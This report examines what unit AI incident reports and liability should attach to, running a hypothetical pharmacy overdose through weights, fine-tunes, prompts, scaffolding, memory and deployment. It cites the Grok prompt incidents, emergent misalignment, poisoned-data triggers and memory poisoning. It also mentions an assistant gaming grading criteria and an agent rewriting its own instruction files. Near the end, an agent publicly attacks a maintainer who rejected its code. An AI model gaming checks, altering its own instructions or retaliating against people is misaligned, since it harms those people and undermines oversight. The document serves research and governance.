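# What unit of an AI system incident reports and liability should attach to

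## The parts of a deployed AI system and what reports and liability are for

When an AI system contributes to an injury, a financial loss or some other harm, someone may file an incident report or sue for compensation. An incident report is a structured record of what happened, filed with a regulator, a public database or the company that runs the system. Whoever files the report or lawsuit has to name the thing that went wrong, which could be a file of numbers, a paragraph of instructions, a single conversation, a product or a company. The thing they name is the unit of the report or lawsuit. The choice of unit matters because a report that names only a company gives an engineer little to investigate, and a file of numbers cannot be the defendant in a lawsuit.

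There are many candidates because few firms build an AI product from start to finish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Apart from those three companies and the Chinese developers, the makers had added their own layers to another company's base model, a general model on which other firms build products.

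### From weights to deployment

The lowest layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A language model computes its output from these numbers and the text it receives, and anyone who copies the numbers has copied the model. The developer, the firm that trains and supplies the model, controls the weights. Developers also update models already in use, and the updates can have effects they did not expect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

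A fine-tune is a model made by training a base model further on extra data, such as clinical notes. The training produces a new set of weights, and the firm that does it is called a modifier.

The system prompt is the layer above the weights. It contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's words each time the model runs. Whoever builds the product usually writes it, and can edit it without retraining the model. In May 2025, a system prompt change led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

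Scaffolding is the code around a model that assembles its inputs, calls its tools and passes on its outputs. It can fail while the model works normally, as in Ezell and colleagues' example of a programming agent that cannot fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages. Memory, or the memory state, is information that the system saves from earlier sessions and feeds back to the model. The operator generally decides whether to keep it, but its contents come from users' conversations. Tools are the outside programs and accounts that the system can use, such as a browser, a database or a means of payment. A third party often runs them and may have no dealings with the firm that made the agent.

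An instance is one running copy of a model working on one conversation or task. A popular service runs a great many instances at once from the same weights. A deployment is a system put to a particular use for particular users by a particular operator. The operator is the firm or person that puts the system to use under its own control, roughly the "deployer" of the EU AI Act. A deployment may last for years while everything inside it changes, so this report uses "configuration" to mean the weights, prompt, scaffolding, memory, tools and settings that together determined the system's behaviour at a given moment.

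One firm may control most of a deployed system or very little of it. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffolding for its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent runs. HubSpot, which makes business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets its customers fill in prompt templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

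### The pharmacy case

In a hypothetical case, developer A supplies a base model. B, a health-software firm, fine-tunes it on clinical text and sells the fine-tuned model with its own scaffolding. C, a pharmacy chain, puts B's product on its website as an assistant and adds a system prompt, a memory of each customer's earlier visits and a tool that looks up medicines in a database. A customer asks how much of a medicine to take. The assistant gives a dose that is far too high, and the customer follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

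Any layer could be at fault. The pace of change below is a rough guide, since firms differ widely.

| Layer | Who controls it here | How often it changes | How it could produce the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A | Months between models, with smaller updates in between | A's training text included an outdated dosing table |
| Fine-tune | B | Whenever B retrains or moves to a newer base model | B's examples rewarded confident answers that skipped the patient's age |
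| System prompt | C | At any time, within minutes | An instruction to keep replies short removed the warning |
| Scaffolding | B | With each software release | The code dropped the units, and micrograms became milligrams |
| Memory | C stores it, customers fill it | Every session | A saved note gave the body weight of another family member |
| Tools | C connects them, a supplier may run them | Whenever the supplier changes the data or the service | The database did not respond and the model answered without it |
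| Instance | C's service starts and stops it | A new one for each conversation | Models choose words partly at random, and this run went badly where most would not |
| Deployment | C | Months or years | C offered dosing advice with no pharmacist checking it |

The customer sees the same sentence in every row. The failures in two rows can also combine, as when a tool fails and a fine-tune has made the model too ready to answer anyway. Blaming "the model" is therefore a guess until someone has investigated. Staufer and colleagues hold that safety-critical behaviour in agents comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities.

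Knowledge, like control, is divided among the firms in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) sets out who knows what. In the pharmacy case, A knows its model's limitations and common failures but doesn't know that anyone will ask the model about this medicine. B adapts the model for the setting where the harm occurs, often with fewer technical resources than A. C understands the use best but may not know about the weaknesses upstream. (The paper calls a firm in B's position a "deployer", a term the EU AI Act uses for firms in C's position.) *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that tends to result. The downstream firm says the supplier's model caused the problem, the supplier says the downstream firm integrated it badly, and poor records make it hard to tell which is right.

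### Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, even indirectly, from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The customer's stay in hospital qualifies, and would still qualify if the customer had used the assistant in a way that C never intended, because "use" includes misuse.

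An AI hazard is an event or state of affairs involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to such an incident. If a pharmacist had noticed the dose in time, the OECD would count that near miss as a hazard. Some other definitions, including the one the public AI Incident Database follows, group near misses with actual harms. Perset and Aranda add that hazards lie in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in models.

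The term "vulnerability" comes from digital security. *Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (Bernat, 2023), also written for the OECD, applies it to technical weaknesses in products and information systems that someone can exploit to do damage. If hidden text in a customer's message could switch off the assistant's dose limit, that would be a vulnerability even if nobody ever tried it. For AI, it is useful to extend the term slightly to include weaknesses that need no attacker, such as a tendency to confuse two drug names, as long as nobody has yet linked them to any harm.

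The terms "vulnerability" and "incident" suggest different units. A vulnerability is a flaw in a component that lasts until someone repairs it, so a report of one naturally names the component and its version. An incident is an event with a date, a place and a victim, and whoever reports it has to work backwards to the component, which may not be possible.

### What reports are for and what liability is for

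*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the usual case for reporting, which is that policymakers and organisations can learn from harms elsewhere, prevent repeats and identify high-risk systems. The model is reporting in aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators use reports to reconstruct single accidents and to find patterns across many.

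Those two uses need different information. Explaining one overdose requires the system's full configuration at that moment, including the contents of its memory. Noticing that customers of four pharmacy chains have received the same bad advice requires much less detail, but all four reports must name the shared component in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists a third possible purpose, which is only to flag an event for someone else to investigate, and treats the choice among these purposes as unsettled. So reporting may need more than one unit, even before considering liability.

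Liability compensates the person harmed and deters future harm by making carelessness or defective goods expensive.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The injured person must show that the product was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. The maker can't avoid liability just by showing that it took care. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to the makers of defective software and components, as the law defines those terms.

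Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable firm would have done, and thereby caused the harm. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility for a machine that fails depends on which risks its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. If Selbst is right, the customer could be badly hurt and still lose a negligence claim against all three firms.

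Strict liability thus directs a court to the condition of a thing, and negligence to the conduct of a firm.

Reporting and liability might need different units. An investigator wants the smallest part that explains the behaviour, while a claimant wants a legal person with money or insurance. Learning that the fault lay in a saved note about body weight is of little use to the claimant unless somebody is legally responsible for the note. Combining reporting with liability could also discourage candour. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders, and those incentives would presumably get worse if a report also served as a legal claim against its author.

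But the purposes of reports and liability may overlap. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Compensation is a purpose of liability. Prevention is a purpose of both, since liability can deter harm, though it deters poorly if the firm held liable could not have changed the faulty layer. A court also needs much of the information in a good incident report to establish causation. If reports and lawsuits attach to different units, someone must be able to connect the two.

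### Five questions for any candidate unit

The same five questions apply to weights, prompts, agents, deployments and firms, but their importance can differ depending on who is asking. The third matters most to someone looking for a cause, while the fifth matters most to an injured person who has hospital bills to pay.

1. Can an outsider identify it? The customer, a doctor or a journalist sees C's website and little else. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, there was no documented default practice of telling people that they were dealing with an AI, let alone which one. If only insiders can name the unit, the first report has to come from the firms with the most to lose by making it.

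2. Does it stay the same until someone examines the case? Lawsuits can take years, and C can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon. A unit that has since changed may still serve if somebody kept an exact copy, so this is partly a question about records.

3. Does changing it change the behaviour? This is a test of causal relevance. An investigator can swap C's prompt, hold everything else fixed, repeat the customer's question many times and count the bad doses. C could change its registered name without altering a single reply.

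4. Can someone fix it? Bernat separates code owners, who write a correction, from system owners, who have to install it and put right their own settings. Both can matter: A may repair its model while C goes on running the old version. The reverse problem also occurs. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update to a base model can carry new errors into a product without the deploying firm's knowledge, and that the firm may be unable to reverse it.

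5. Is there a party behind it able to pay? Weights, prompts and instances own nothing. Firms do, but a small modifier such as B may not have enough, and a large supplier may have used its bargaining power to disclaim responsibility in the contract. Such a clause settles who bears the cost between A and B. It does not by itself bind a customer who never agreed to it.

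## Model weights and fine-tunes as the unit

A language model's weights hold everything it has learned, so they are an obvious thing to name in an incident report. Ezell and colleagues count training data and learning methods among the "system factors" behind incidents, which stay the same from one use to the next and can cause a class of failures. The New York Times, for example, found that one of OpenAI's GPT models could reproduce many of its articles, because OpenAI had trained the model on them. If developer A's training text included an outdated dosing table, every pharmacy and hospital that runs A's model may get the outdated doses.

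Weights are also good evidence. They are a file, so A can keep an exact copy for an investigator to test years later.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a different one. If A records the hash of its model on release day, and the file it hands to a court two years later has the same hash, the court can be confident that the two files are identical.

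A matching hash can show that this file produced the overdose only if somebody logged the hash alongside the conversation. Only someone who holds the file can compute the hash, so the customer can't, and neither can B if it reaches A's model over the internet.

A hash mismatch proves even less, because a model's file can change without its behaviour changing. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists changes that cannot alter behaviour, including saving the model in a different file format, which is enough to change the hash. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, changes nearly every number in the file. The study classes it as a change that does affect behaviour, usually for the worse, but mild quantisation often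 makes little practical difference.

Further training also changes the hash, sometimes with no visible effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the same model that was instructed to answer only in German. After ten passes through the lists, the retrained model still never answered in German.

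A product's behavior can also change while the hash of its main weights file stays the same. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in small extra matrices, which firms often save as a separate file. If B uses LoRA this way, the large file on its servers still has A's hash, and an incident report that gave only that hash would point to the wrong firm.

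A hash is too specific for grouping incidents. Four pharmacy chains that run A's model in four file formats would report four unrelated hashes. Somebody has to decide what counts as the same model, then keep a register of which hashes belong to each model.

### When a fine-tune becomes a new model

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to the Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the question of when a model becomes new has a technical answer, because they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

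The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an answer that depends on who does the training. If A continues to train its own model, the result is still the same model, however many different files A produces along the way. If another firm modifies the model, that firm becomes the provider of a new one only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.)

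The Commission adds an indicator that is simpler for firms to check, based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier counts as a provider if its own training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a short piece of text. Suppose A's model has 70 billion weights and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. B then fine-tunes all the weights with three passes through 100 million tokens of clinical text.

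- A's original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- The threshold, one third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴
- B's fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰

B is below the threshold by a factor of nearly 17,000. To reach it, B would have to train on 5 trillion tokens.

If A keeps its compute secret and B cannot estimate it, B uses a fixed substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In the example, the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²², or 1/63 of the true threshold. B would therefore face a stricter test because of A's secrecy, but would still pass it easily.

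The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Otherwise, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even though it did not make the change. Orrick sees an exception where the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reach a similar result by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranded high-risk systems, but think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid that result. Whether B becomes responsible could therefore depend more on what it names the product than on what data it trains the model on.

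It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when B never holds the weights. Some developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. On that reading, A might count as having modified its own model, using clinical data that B chose.

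A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model carries systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including reporting serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding and expressly do not apply to liability law, so they don't determine who compensates the customer.

### Small fine-tunes with large effects

The one-third rule assumes that a small amount of training makes a small difference. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, are the main evidence against this assumption.

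In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. Asked about other subjects, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code came with an educational purpose. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards and 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

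Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, then had it complete 240 unfinished sentences. A second AI model scored the completions. They also trained the same models on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about hunting the person down and shooting them when trained on insecure code.

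If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the whole training run used 2.7 million tokens. For a model originally trained on ten trillion tokens, that is less than a millionth of the original compute, and the Commission's threshold is more than a million times higher than what the run used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises the same objection to compute thresholds in general, since fine-tuning with little compute can remove a model's safeguards. It adds that a firm can stop training just below the threshold.

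The effect is far from universal, however. It reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both very large, showed it in each of their two training runs. It also tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the effect by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that it is an avoidable result of overtraining. If so, this bears on negligence, because a careful modifier could save and test intermediate versions of its model.

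Medical data may be harder to handle. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on medical material, early stopping kept the model from becoming generally untruthful in only 67% of cases. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a medical fine-tune on 168 prompts from outside its field, eight times each, and 26.8% of the answers were misaligned. The rates for finance and sports fine-tunes were 34.5% and 27.3%. Researchers built these models to exhibit the effect, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary clinical fine-tune becomes misaligned.

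Differences between base models also make it harder to assign blame. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original model so that investigators can retest it. If A's unmodified model gives the right dose, the fault presumably came from B's changes. But B could train another company's base model on the same clinical data, find no fault, and conclude that A's model was at fault. Both tests could be accurate, since the same 5,400 code examples badly affected one base model and left another unharmed. One reason to still look to B first is that B had both the base model and the data and could have tested the combination before selling it.

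### Alternatives to counting compute

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of the risks that a modification might introduce. A modifier whose review found a major risk would become a provider however little compute it had used. They also want any firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer in product liability law, so that the same party is responsible under both. The review would probably catch some modifiers that the Commission's rule misses. For example, a firm fine-tuning a model to answer questions about medicines can foresee that it might give wrong doses. But a review finds only the risks that somebody thinks of, and it is hard to see how anyone reviewing a set of insecure code would have predicted threats with a gun.

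Another option is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. The first compares the two models' capability profiles, which are scores for broad abilities. The second compares their answers question by question and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

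Suppose the original and the fine-tune each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with those scores would both be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and make the same mistake on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree about 65% of the time. If the original and the fine-tune agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. A score of 1 would mean identical answers, and a score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

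Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models do so many things, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. Their preference looks wrong for the pharmacy case. A fine-tune that had become unreliable only about doses would have almost the same broad profile as before, so it would still count as A's model. The question-by-question method could detect the change if the test included dosing questions.

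A single score for misbehaviour has a similar weakness. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous content. Fine-tunes with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become more common. Two incident reports of a "misaligned fine-tune" may therefore describe unrelated faults.

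### A fault that neither dataset explains

In the second part of the experiment with the German-speaking model, all 5,000 number lists were replies to a user called Michael. Clarke and colleagues mixed them with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, and trained Qwen3-8B on the mixture. No list in either set contained a word of German, but the trained model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

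Clarke and colleagues call the Michael lists "poisoned" and the others "clean". More poisoned data did not have the same effect. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German. When they held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

They propose a statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the number-listing task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects. It tends to link the German habit to the task, so the habit does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which makes the name a better predictor of the habit than the task.

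The researchers found the same pattern with harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under a system prompt that told it to do whatever passed the grading. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The rate did not rise under a normal assistant prompt.

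Suppose a company buys clinical conversations from a supplier and trains a model on a mix of those conversations and its own records. The supplier found nothing wrong with a test model trained on the conversations alone, and the company's records are harmless by themselves, but the model trained on both has a fault. A report that blamed "the training data" would have to list both datasets and their proportions to be useful.

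Reading the data may not reveal the problem either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. These results are a reason to name and test the finished fine-tune rather than what went into it.

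### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with its own short document, called a model card. The card states the model's version, intended uses and limitations, and gives test results for different groups of people.

Large developers now publish long documents, often called system cards, when they release a model. These typically cover the model and the developer's own safeguards, and report safety tests on both. Hacker and Holweg would use the system card to record how the base model performs on standard tests in general use. They want the firm that customises the model to run a second set of tests in the setting where people will use it.

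A system card thus describes the developer's release, not the product the customer uses. A's card doesn't cover B's clinical data or C's prompt and medicines database. The AI Act requires providers to tell downstream firms about a model's intended tasks, its training data and how to integrate it, with some exemptions for open-source models. Below the one-third threshold, B has no matching duty under the rules for general-purpose models, so the layer that caused the overdose might have no documentation unless another law requires it. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would help fill this gap.

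### Testing whether one model descends from another

If B won't say which model it built on, an outsider can compare the outputs of B's model with those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies on fine-tuning usually leaving much of a model's behaviour unchanged. The tester sends many random prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected descendant and a group of unrelated models. If the suspected descendant's outputs match the parent's significantly more often than the unrelated models' outputs do, the tester concludes that it probably descends from the parent.

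The comparison group is necessary because unrelated models sometimes give the same answer by coincidence, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Heavy fine-tuning reduces the resemblance, which makes descendants easier to miss.

How much the errors matter depends on how the test is used. Suppose a test finds 90% of true descendants and wrongly flags 2% of other models. A regulator applies it to 1,000 products, of which 50 run on descendants of A's model. The test flags 45 of those and 19 others, so about 30% of its flags are wrong. That would be accurate enough for deciding whom to question about a fault that many products may have inherited, but it would be weak evidence against any one firm. Even a correct result shows only that B's model came from A's, and the faulty dose may still have come from B's training.

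### The five questions

| Question | A's weights | B's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider identify it? | Exactly, if A publishes the file; otherwise only with A's help | Rarely; a descent test may suggest the parent model but not the version of the fine-tune |
| Does it stay the same? | A saved file does, but A has to keep it after moving customers to a newer model | A saved file does, and LoRA files are small enough to keep every version cheaply |
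| Does changing it change the behaviour? | Yes, but swapping in another base model changes so much else that the result is hard to interpret | Yes, and running the base model without the fine-tune is a fairly clean comparison |
| Can someone fix it? | A can retrain it, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded | B can withdraw it, stop training earlier or change the data |
| Is there a party able to pay? | Often a large company, though it may never have seen the data behind the fault | B, which may be small and is probably not a "provider" under the one-third rule |

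The fine-tune is the better unit for an engineer in this case, because B can remove it, test the base model alone and repair the fine-tune without waiting for A. The advantage for the injured customer is less clear, since B may be unable to pay.

The comparison in the third row also works only if the investigator recreates the conditions of the original conversation. Under a normal assistant prompt, Clarke and colleagues' misaligned model behaved about as well as an untrained one. An investigator who matched the weights by hash but tested them under the wrong system prompt would have found nothing unusual.

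## System prompts, scaffolding and memory as the unit

The same weights can produce very different chatbots under different system prompts. 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its personas, which included a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" instructed to hold wild theories about everything. An investigator who received a complaint about "Grok" would need to know which persona the user had been talking to.

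A model's behavior also depends on its settings and tools. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of new models, writes that xAI's Grok 4 Fast uses the same weights whether it answers at once or reasons first, and that a single parameter switches between the two. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When the order database limits requests, the agent can't look anything up and gives generic advice. Anyone who later tests the same model with a working database will get good answers and may conclude that the customer was mistaken.

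Even the system prompt can consist of more than one text. Willison (2025) reported signs that when other firms build on OpenAI's GPT-5, the model receives a hidden prompt in addition to the one those firms write. In the pharmacy case, the model might therefore receive instructions from A that C has never seen, as well as C's own.

### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. For "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the bot kept bringing up white genocide in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white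 farmers. Chatbot answers usually vary, but Golbeck saw Grok make nearly the same points each time and inferred that someone had written the response in by hand.

xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. An employee's "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but, as it admitted in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the employee had got round it. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to stop unreviewed edits. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported.

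*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that xAI disclosed neither who made the change nor how. A version of the wording circulated, but it came from Grok, and chatbots do not reliably report their own instructions.

That Thursday, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same edit. If that is right, two incidents that look unrelated in a database had one cause, and only a report that named the prompt version would connect them. The explanation is hard to check without knowing when xAI restored the old prompt, because the South Africa replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday.

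Restoring a prompt doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour. In February 2025 an xAI engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that tests in April found Grok still avoiding its earlier criticism of the two men. The article suggests xAI may also have used other controls, such as fine-tuning.

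### Grok in July 2025

The July incident was worse, and its cause was harder to find. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended the bot's replies that day. Its explanation changed over the course of the week:

- On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration", as PolitiFact (2025) recorded. Another post that day, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), spoke of updating "the model".
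- On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
- Late on Friday, xAI blamed a software update that had added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input.

An incident report based on the company's statements would have attributed the failure to the weights on Tuesday but to the scaffolding by Saturday, because the faulty instructions had come from code that ran before the model.

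Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. xAI used ablations, removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour went away, and traced the problem to three instructions. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they made the bot reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

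xAI was publishing its prompts by then, as it had promised in May, and this turned out to mislead people. Two days after the incident, Willison guessed that the culprit was a line encouraging well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. When xAI's explanation arrived, Willison found that the wording it blamed had never appeared in the published prompts. Employees were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and the harmful text had come in by another route. xAI then published the bot's new prompt.

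### The model, the prompt or the editing process

Some observers doubted that a few lines of text could do this. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that other companies' models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism" by a small prompt change. The blogger thezvi thought the same in *No, Grok, No* and suspected fine-tuning, though the post predates xAI's explanation and concerns a different line of the prompt. Patrick Hall, a data ethics teacher interviewed for NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), pointed to the unfiltered online text that language models learn from.

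However, thezvi also reported that only the public bot misbehaved, while the private Grok tab stayed normal. xAI keeps prompts for both in its public repository. If both ran on the same weights, the comparison points to the prompt and the surrounding code, but outsiders could not confirm that they did.

Both sides may be right. xAI's ablations showed that Grok behaved badly with the three instructions and stopped doing so without them. The critics predict that another company's model would have behaved acceptably with the same instructions. If so, either a different prompt or a more robust model would have prevented the harm, and a report that named only the prompt or only the model would leave the other uninvestigated. xAI had a reason to blame the prompt, because it was launching its Grok 4 model that same week and wanted developers to build on it.

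The editing process is the most convincing unit for the May incident. The prompt was the immediate cause, but xAI already had a rule that should have stopped the edit, and an employee had made a similar unapproved change three months earlier. The July statement doesn't describe anyone breaking a rule, but a process that tested the bot's complete input before release, including anything the code added, might have caught the old instructions. A process belongs to a company, so this finding favors the firm over the layers as the unit.

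Replacing the weights didn't stop the bad behaviour, which reached the new model through text that the old one had left behind. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when someone asked for its surname, searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, which led to "undesirable results". xAI fixed this by adding an instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity.

### How memory works

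Agents with memory reuse old text by design. A language model's weights don't normally change while people use it, so anything an agent carries over from one session to the next is text that the scaffolding saved in a file or database.

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents around the clock, keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and notes about its surroundings in TOOLS.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the program inserts these files into the system prompt each time the model runs. The agent doesn't decide whether to read them, but it can edit them, and any edit becomes part of its instructions the next time it runs. The program also runs the agent at intervals, so the agent can change its own instructions when nobody is talking to it.

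Such a file can have four kinds of author:

- The operator usually writes the first version.
- Users add to it by stating facts or preferences.
- The agent writes its own notes. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user describes finding that the agent had added a short section to its SOUL.md about things it had learned.
- An outsider can contribute without ever having access to the file, if the agent reads a web page or an email and saves something from it.

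Security researchers call this memory poisoning when an outsider does it on purpose. Suppose in January the pharmacy assistant reads a document containing a false statement about a customer's tolerance for a medicine, and saves the statement as fact. In October, the customer asks about that medicine and gets a dangerous dose. The October conversation contains no attack, and the weights, the prompt and the code are as their makers intended.

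The same thing can happen without an attacker. An assistant might correctly save a child's weight and the fact that the child needs a certain medicine, then combine the two a year later, when the weight is out of date.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, collected the views of 23 experts on what a security report about an agent should contain. They want the report to include the memory's version number, or a full copy if the agent can write to it, and a record of every read and write. They also warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a compromise planted gradually. In the pharmacy example, the log of the January session could be gone by July. The warning is mainly about the future, since they acknowledge that few attacks of this kind have been documented and that criminals still mostly prefer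 cheaper methods such as phishing.

### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, judged that an AI agent was behind the account and closed the request. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. It later posted an apology.

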